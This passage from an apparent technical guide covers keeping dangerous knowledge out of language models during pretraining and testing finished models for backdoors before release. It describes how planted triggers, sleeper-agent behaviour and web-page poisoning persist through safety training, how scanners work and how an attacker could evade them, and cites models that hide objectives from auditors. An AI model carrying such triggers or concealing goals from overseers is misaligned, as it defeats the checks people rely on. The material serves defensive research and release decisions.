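At the largest size, an ordinary model needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with removal, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with document filtering. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to bring the model trained with removal back to the ordinary level as to do the same for a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to erase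 knowledge a model has already learned. The model trained with document filtering required only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model.

The filtered models lost a little knowledge of biology, the subject nearest to medicine. They were also poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer would struggle to teach them to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease. Teaching them to refuse all medical questions was easier. After the same refusal training, the model trained with removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more of other requests. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to recognise that it has never seen such words before.

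Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more borderline text, but this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. The researchers warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

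### Put the capability in a removable module

Filtering leaves the developer with no model to offer a hospital or security company that has good reason to use the deleted material. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for training a model with parts that the developer can switch on for some users and off for others.

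A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that processes the internal vector at each position. GRAM adds several small blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the incoming vector, E₁ is the large core block and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on a piece of training text decides which parts take part:

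1. For a batch of text about virology, the training software switches on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module. It updates the rest of the model only part of the time, in the main experiment with a probability of one half.
2. For a batch of general text, it uses and updates the core. In a fifth of these batches it also switches on a module chosen at random, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
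3. When the model is in use, the server switches on only the modules that the customer may use. Before releasing the weights, the developer can delete the others.

The virology module learns most of what is specific to virology, because the core gets fewer updates from that text. When the server sets the module's m to 0, it removes the module's contribution from every layer. The label never appears in the text, so a user cannot turn the module on by typing it. An attacker would have to gain control of the server's settings or use an authorised customer's account.

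The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The developer could use the core alone or add any one of the four modules, which made five versions. Filtering requires training a separate model for each version. GRAM produced all five in one run, with the same computation as a single ordinary model, and they closely matched the filtered models.

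A set of modules can also serve customers who need several subjects. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching on all four did not make the model worse at virology. A developer who needs only one public and one restricted version saves much less, at most half of the training. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer who uses filtering could produce those two versions with less training by training the public model first and then teaching a copy the missing material.

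Roland and colleagues measure success by a compute ratio. They find the point in the ordinary model's training when it predicted a subject as well as the tested model does, then divide the compute used by then by the total. A ratio of 1 means the tested model does as well as the ordinary model, so a removed subject should have a low ratio. In a small experiment with children's stories, a removed topic had a ratio of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, while kept topics averaged 0.95 and 0.96 respectively. The removed topic's ratios were still fairly high because most of the skill needed to predict a story about deadlines comes from other stories.

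To test whether removal lasts, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from the removed subject, about half a million tokens. This is a weak attack, since the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more complete and harder to reverse as size increased. However, the two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to their settings.

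GRAM did best when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, the removed subjects had an average ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering has to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, so the whole model learns from them. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text. The researchers think the virology module then learns most of what is in these papers because it already responds to virology, but they have not tested this directly. The explanation assumes that labels are missing at random, whereas an attacker would try to get particular pages mislabelled as harmless.

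A simpler method, in which the developer trains the base model on general text and then adds a small adapter for each subject, did equally well when the labels were complete. But the adapters interfered with each other when combined, and with half the labels missing, the method did no better than filtering.

Neither experiment included post-training, and the researchers do not know whether it would weaken the separation. If a developer fine-tuned the assistant with every module switched on, the core might learn things that the modules were supposed to hold. The researchers also measured how well the models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what an assistant can do for an attacker.

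### Reserve part of the existing network

Selective gradient masking, the method of Shilov and colleagues, uses the same idea but has one removable part. The developer reserves a small share of the model's existing parameters for the unwanted subject. Text labelled with that subject passes through the whole model but updates only the reserved parameters. For text labelled as harmless, the software switches the reserved parameters off, so the other parameters learn to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

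The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore that knowledge, compared with 13 million after unlearning. Restoring it also took 92 million tokens after a strict filter that deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science as well as biology, and 85 million after a filter for biology alone. The method therefore resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but it removed more biology for a given loss of other knowledge. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

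This method also tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. In models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, Spanish stories that weren't labeled taught the remaining parameters less as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, so the trend is only weak evidence about large ones. There is stronger evidence that GRAM works in larger models, and it is the better choice for a developer who needs several versions. Gradient masking suits a developer who wants to remove a single subject for all users and doesn't trust the classifier.

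### What a cooldown changes

A cooldown costs almost nothing, but it only makes the token optional and does not erase it. Suppose b is a reserved token, e(b) is its vector and L is the training loss on a document. If b doesn't occur in the document, its vector plays no part in how the model reads the text, so

∂L/∂e(b) = 0

and training has no reason to change it. Some models use the same vectors for reading and writing. In these, the cooldown alters e(b) slightly, because the model learns not to write the token.

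The other parameters do change, which may weaken the link between the token and the text it used to mark. But as with a planted trigger, text that never contains the token does little to correct the link. Web addresses still steered Gao and colleagues' model after its cooldown.

The developer could try to break the link between the harm token and harmful text by training on documents in which harmless text follows the token. This gives the token a new meaning, but the harmful text has already shaped the rest of the model, so fine-tuning may bring the harmful output back. The developer could also overwrite the token's vector with random numbers before releasing the weights. Someone who has the weights could then look for a different input with the same effect, and it is unclear how hard that would be. Both measures may be worth taking for a finished model that already contains a harm token,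 but filtering the text before training is safer.

The cooldown also needs clean sources of its own. In tests before post-training, models' choices changed more when Tice and colleagues added their documents only near the end of training than when they spread the same kind of documents over the whole run. Poisoned pages that fall in the cooldown might also have a stronger effect.

### Detach the cue after training

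Inoculation prompting, described earlier, leaves behind an instruction that can bring the unwanted behaviour back. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter that makes the model show the unwanted trait. The developer attaches the adapter while training on flawed examples and detaches it afterwards. Since the adapter already supplies the trait, the rest of the model should learn less of it, and whatever it does learn should depend on the adapter being attached.

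The design gives good reason to expect the "Fewer Surprising Backdoors" of the paper's title. The cue for the behaviour is an adapter, a set of weights that the finished model lacks, so nobody can type it, and users of a hosted model can't attach it. Someone who stole both the adapter and the model's weights could recombine them, so the developer should delete the adapter after training.

The researchers say the method is not a complete safeguard. The basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the useful skill than inoculation prompting did. Other versions kept more of the skill, but it is hard to predict before training which version will suit a particular task.

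Detaching the adapter also leaves in place other regularities in the flawed examples, such as a programming language. These can act as cues, as they did in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which examines seven experiments with inoculation prompts, warns of the same problem. The test set should therefore include prompts that resemble the flawed examples in subject and format.

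### Access tiers around one model

A developer can offer different levels of access without changing pretraining. Every customer uses the same underlying model, but the public version has strong safeguards and the version for approved organisations has fewer. Rathi and Radford note that developers who keep a frontier model's weights private can use classifiers to stop users from reaching its dangerous capabilities.

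This approach has practical advantages over modules. The developer trains one model and needs no subject labels on the pretraining text. If a safeguard blocks too many innocent questions, the developer can adjust it in days, whereas fixing a filtering mistake may require another training run. Customers with a legitimate need also get a model that learned everything together, so there is no risk that a module is too small for its subject.

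With control tokens, the dangerous knowledge remains in the model behind the safeguards. A jailbreak that defeats the safeguards can reach it, and a thief who copies the weights gets the restricted version along with the public one. If the developer had instead kept that knowledge in a separate module and deleted the module from the public model, nobody could extract it by jailbreaking or stealing that model. A thief would have to steal the full model or retrain the stolen one on the dangerous material.

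A developer can combine the two approaches. *Deep Ignorance* suggests training a hosted model on filtered text and giving trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. This design relies on the model's ability to use supplied facts, which is a weakness when the weights are public. The developer can update the database or withdraw access without retraining. But facts in a database may not replace what a model learns from reading many examples, so this design is more promising for reference questions than for skills such as finding flaws in software.

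### The designs compared

The table assumes that the attacker knows every control token. "Public weights" means that the attacker can also fine-tune the model.

| Design | What remains reachable | Dependence on labels | Cost | Largest test | Protection against outside poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens with a cooldown | The marked behaviour, by sending the token | High, since labels define the token | Labelling | 8 billion parameters | None, and pages that a filter would delete stay in |
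| Added good examples | The bad examples in the ordinary text, perhaps through role-play | None | About 1% more text, and 2 to 4 points on capability tests | 6.9 billion parameters, plus a smaller dose on a model like o4-mini | None shown |
| Document filtering | Facts supplied in the prompt, and with public weights whatever fine-tuning restores | High, since missed documents teach the whole model | Under 1% more computation, some useful text, one run per version | 6.9 billion parameters | Only for poison that looks like the deleted subject |
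| Token filtering | As for document filtering, but fine-tuning takes longer | High, though wider deletion compensates | A small classifier, some knowledge of nearby subjects | 1.8 billion parameters | As for document filtering |
| GRAM | What the core has learned, and modules the attacker can switch on | Moderate | One run for all versions, slightly larger model | 5 billion parameters | Only for poison that a removed module absorbs |
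| Selective gradient masking | What the remaining parameters have learned | Moderate | About 6% more computation | 254 million parameters | Only for poison that the removed part absorbs |
| Inoculation adapters | Behaviour tied to other patterns in the flawed examples | The developer must know which examples are flawed | An extra adapter, some loss of the useful skill | Fine-tuning, not pretraining | None for flaws the developer doesn't know about |
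| Access tiers around one model | Everything, by a jailbreak or with public weights | None in pretraining | Building and running the safeguards | Safeguards on frontier models | Safeguards may stop the resulting action |

The last column is weak throughout because these designs deal with text that the developer has recognised as sensitive, and a poisoner's text need not look sensitive. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective poison was ordinary technical prose that recommended a command. A filter for dangerous biology would keep such a page, and a labelling system might even mark it "high". GRAM would treat the page as general text and train the core on it, so the trigger would be present in every version, including the one with all modules removed.

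Removing every control token would not help against such a page either, because the attacker's trigger doesn't depend on them. A developer who uses modules or filtering to keep dangerous knowledge out of reach therefore still has to protect the corpus from outsiders by checking comments, sources and repeated recommendations.

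## Test the finished model and decide on release

A developer has to test what the control tokens in the inventory do in the finished model, and whether the model has triggers that nobody recorded. The first test can be nearly complete because the inventory is finite. Nobody can list the unknown triggers, so a search that finds none is much weaker evidence.

### Test every known token

Testers should send each control token alone and paired with every other token, then try its plain-text spelling and near synonyms, and calculate the attacker's gain each time. An inventory of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, so sending 1,000 requests for each token and each pair produces 210,000 answers, a small job for a company that can pretrain a model. A source line with two million possible values has too many to test this way, so testers have to pick the most common addresses, those with the worst content and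 a random sample of the rest.

With 210 comparisons, about ten would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no token had any effect. Testers should repeat any significant comparison on new requests before acting on the result.

Near variants of a trigger need testing because they often work even if nobody trained the model on them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. A larger model, Phi-4-mini, was less sensitive to fragments.

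Other backdoors are narrower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a test that developers could copy. The researchers tried 42 phrases in 10 categories, varying a known trigger's numbers, capitals, spacing and punctuation. The model responded to a smaller set of phrases than they expected. They had thought it would respond to anything with the trigger's structure. They also included the exact trigger, because if it had no effect, the test itself would be faulty.

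Some prompts raise the rate of bad answers in any model, whatever its training. *Inoculation Adapters* corrects for this by subtracting the same prompt's effect on the model before fine-tuning:

strength = [U(trained, P) − U(trained, N)] − [U(original, P) − U(original, N)]

U is the rate of unwanted behaviour, P is the prompt under test and N is a neutral prompt. Suppose that, compared with the neutral prompt, a prompt about adventure sports raises the rate of reckless advice from 3% to 12% in the trained model and from 2% to 8% in the original. The strength is 9 − 6 = 3 percentage points. For a control token from pretraining, no earlier model exists, so the best comparison is a model trained on the same text without markers.

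Testers should run the whole set before and after post-training. The first test shows which tokens the model links with harmful text, early enough for the developer to change the post-training data. The second shows what users can get the model to produce. It must use the exact model the developer will release, because training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different models. When Dubiński and colleagues gave their inoculated models a harmless instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler and others claimed it up to 90% of the time.

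### What zero failures can show

If a token produces no harmful answers in n independent trials, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. An attacker who can send 10,000 such requests might then get ten harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

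The trials also have to be independent. If testers send 100 different requests 30 times each, they get 3,000 answers but have tested only 100 requests. The agent experiments of Hu and colleagues suggest that successes can be concentrated on a few requests. In that case, the test shows only that no more than about 3% of requests are vulnerable.

The limit applies only to the kind of input the testers sent. Three thousand clean answers to prompts without a trigger give no evidence of how the model responds to prompts that contain one.

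### Benchmarks and safety training are no substitute

Ordinary benchmarks contain no triggers, so a good score is not evidence that a model has no triggers. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o partly on poisonous fish recipes, and it matched the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model that is misaligned on every subject does badly on TruthfulQA, so the test can reveal general misalignment but not misalignment that depends on a cue.

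Safety training doesn't tell the developer whether a model had a backdoor, and it doesn't reliably remove one. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained Claude models to write insecure code or hostile messages when a trigger was present. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise the bad answers, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

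Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, tested Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that repeated a hostile sentence after a trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful answers left the backdoor in place in four of five models. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate removed or mostly removed it in four of five. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later.

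The replication also found exceptions in which ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoors from several sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability. The outcome depended on the model, the training data and even the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training as another partial exception. This method disturbs the model's internal activity during training, and it improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

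In all these experiments the researchers could check whether the trigger still worked because they knew what it was, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. A fall in bad behaviour on ordinary tests doesn't show that the trigger has stopped working, because the cue may lie in a kind of task those tests don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chat prompts reduced misalignment on chat tests to zero, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some agent tests.

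### Triggers that never appear in the training data

Searching the corpus for suspicious strings can't find a trigger that isn't in it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that a model can infer both a trigger and its behaviour from other facts. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's killer Terminator. The training examples contained neither that year nor those goals. The model inferred both from what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

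The Hitler dataset described earlier comes from the same paper. Its 90 examples answer questions about personal matters, such as a favourite composer, and each is harmless alone. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would have no reason to delete any. Training on them together made the model adopt the persona and become misaligned on other subjects too.

Both results come from fine-tuning on small, carefully chosen datasets, so it is unclear how often this happens in pretraining. Bouaziz achieved something similar in pretraining, but with optimised text. For a developer who uses source markers, the practical risk is that the model infers a meaning for a marker value it has never seen. For example, a model trained with years in its source lines may infer a meaning for a future year. Testers should therefore include plausible values that the pipeline never wrote.

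### Search for unknown triggers

Older methods for image and text classifiers try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that changes the output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains why this works poorly for language models. The tester knows neither the trigger nor the target, the vocabulary is huge, and the search tends to oscillate instead of converging.

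Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the opening of its chat template, the part that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
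2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score for a candidate x, averaged over several ordinary prompts, is

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, H measures the randomness of its output, and D measures how likely its normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weights. A low score is suspicious because, when the candidate is a trigger, the model tends to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, produce a narrower range of outputs and become less likely to give its normal answer.

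The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply after a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For a harder behaviour, writing insecure code, it found a working trigger in five of six models. However, by the formula for zero failures, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 20%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing scanners. BAIT relies on a backdoored model completing the attacker's whole target text from its first token, even without the trigger, so it can't work if the target varies. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and its user must know the bad behaviour in advance. Both did worse than Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner on every model family where they finished running, and worse than their developers had reported. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

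Some newer methods look for text related to a trigger. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter sleeper agent, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found a cluster of phrases related to the true trigger, although none of them set off the behaviour. On another model, whose trigger was a passage of Shakespeare, it pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. Such clues can help a human tester decide where to look, but an automatic check that only flags bad output would miss them.

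Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the bad action and wants to find the circumstances that trigger it, such as a certain year. They could reconstruct such triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

Probes of a model's internal activity are accurate when testers have suitable prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes features inside models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. These features did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off is not a reliable repair. The researchers also already knew the trigger, and monitoring the models on ordinary prompts would probably have shown nothing. In the backdoored BERT models in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, the unusual attention pattern appeared only when the trigger was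 present.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 36 of 41 fixed replies and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, in models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Triggers that vary or depend on context |
| BAIT, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Token probabilities and a fixed target | 43% to 92% in three model families; too slow to finish on a fourth | Varied outputs, and poison without a trigger |
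| ICLScan, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Knowledge of the bad behaviour | 0% to 67% in four model families | Unknown behaviour |
| Probes, as summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | The weights and prompts that set off the behaviour | Separation above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, on sleeper agents built for research | Triggers that no test prompt contains |
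| Reconstruction by Qin and colleagues | The weights and the bad action | Works on toy backdoors, fails in realistic settings | Arbitrary strings |

None of these results shows that a scanner would catch a trigger planted through web pages. Bullwinkel and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning on examples in chat format, and the scanner uses that same format to draw those examples out. The most effective poison of Hu and colleagues was prose, which the opening of a chat template may not draw out. Their everyday file paths also give the scanner no single string to recover.

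An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the partial matches that make the search easier. Attackers can also use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer among several.

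Human testers who only talk to the model may not do better. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and has published a replica of it as a benchmark for auditing methods. The model withstands testing by people who see only its answers.

### Measure the search with harmless triggers

The developer can find out how good its search is by planting triggers that a separate testing team doesn't know about. The harmless strings suggested earlier for measuring the poisoning risk can also be used for this. The set should also include other kinds of triggers, such as a topic, a writing style and a combination of two ordinary words.

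Suppose the company plants ten fixed strings and ten topics, and its testers find nine of the strings and one of the topics. If the testers then find no other trigger, the remaining probability that a particular kind of trigger is present is

p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Here p is the probability before the search, d is the detection rate, and the formula assumes no false alarms. If the company initially put the chance of a planted string and the chance of a planted topic at 2% each, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a string to 0.2% but the chance of a topic only to 1.8%. The company therefore still has little evidence against a planted topic.

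Ten triggers of each kind give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a scanner finds nine of the ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Harmless triggers may also differ from real ones in ways that affect whether a scanner finds them. Microsoft says its scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model, and a harmless test trigger is much like a fingerprint.

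A developer that uses control tokens can also run an easier check by withholding the token inventory from the testing team and seeing whether the team finds the harm token. If the team misses a token attached to millions of sentences, it is unlikely to find a trigger the model learned from a few thousand documents.

### What official guidance asks for

Because no search can rule out an unknown trigger, official guidance relies heavily on records of where the data came from. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, lists cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the model among the defences against backdoors. For data downloaded from the web, NIST recommends checking cryptographic hashes.

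In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. The agencies recommend that organisations use reliable data sources, track where data comes from, verify its integrity in storage and transit, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. They list poisoned data as one of three main risks, along with the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data.

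The signed record of labels described earlier would meet much of this. Neither document sets a pass mark for a backdoor test, so the developer has to choose its own.

### One release decision, made twice

Suppose a company has trained an 8-billion-parameter chat assistant on text with two kinds of marker. A reserved harm token precedes each sentence that a classifier rated as dangerous, and each web page starts with a source line giving its domain name. The company wants to know whether it can offer the assistant as a hosted service, and whether it can also release the weights.

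The developer sets its limits before testing. Anything an outsider can send may raise the rate at which the model gives useful help with serious crimes by at most 2 percentage points over the best ordinary prompt. On the hosted service, the server filters out the reserved token, so that token has a looser limit of 10 points. It still has a limit because the filter could fail. A marker passes only if the upper end of the 95% range for its increase is below the limit. Each row of the table uses 3,000 different requests with one attempt each.

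| Input | Harmful answers | Gain in points (95% range) | Hosted limit | Open-weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 0% | – | – | – |
| Best ordinary prompt | 2.0% | – | – | – |
| Source line with the worst address found | 2.6% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | 2 | 2 |
| Harm token spelled out in ordinary tokens | 2.3% | 0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0) | 2 | 2 |
| Real harm token | 9.0% | 7.0 (5.9 to 8.1) | 10 | 2 |

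The testers chose the worst address and the best prompt on a separate set of requests. They also sent the harm token's spelling through every channel of the hosted service, and the reserved token never reached the model. The spelled-out version needed its own row because an imitation can work on a model without the real token, as *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* shows for role markers.

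All three markers pass the hosted limits, so the company can launch the service. Its search for unknown triggers found nothing, but the search had the weakness with topics described above. The company therefore limits what a hidden trigger could do. Hu and colleagues recommend running an agent in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work for any trigger, because the agent still has to take the harmful action. The company launches the assistant without the ability to run commands and plans to add it later under those controls.

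The company would reverse the decision if the reserved token reached the model through a file upload, because the 7-point gain would then count against the limit of 2 until the company fixed the fault. The same would apply if the company let customers send token numbers or supply their own chat template. New post-training could change every row, so it would require a new test. If the company found a planted trigger that already causes harm, it would have to withdraw the model, which a hosted service can do the same day.

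The open-weight release fails because anyone with the weights can send the real harm token. The company could overwrite the token's vector and perhaps bring that row below 2 points, but people who download the model can also fine-tune it. The company therefore adds a second test, in which it fine-tunes its own model and the best comparable public model on the same harmful examples, with the same amount of computation. Its own model then gives harmful help 41% of the time and the public model 22%. The 19-point difference is above the limit of 2, so the company keeps the weights private.

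The difference in this second test comes from dangerous material in the training text, so the token is no longer the main problem. The company's best option is to train a new model without that material, using one of the filtering designs compared earlier, and to keep the harm token only for insults. If the new model came within 2 points of the public one after the same fine-tuning, the company could release its weights. It should publish the inventory with them so companies building on the model can test the tokens themselves.

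If every developer only compares its model with what is already public, each release can be 2 points worse than the last, and the permitted level keeps rising. The company can avoid this by also setting a fixed ceiling, such as 25% after fine-tuning. It also needs stronger evidence about unknown triggers than it needed for the hosted service, because it can't recall the released copies if someone finds a trigger later.
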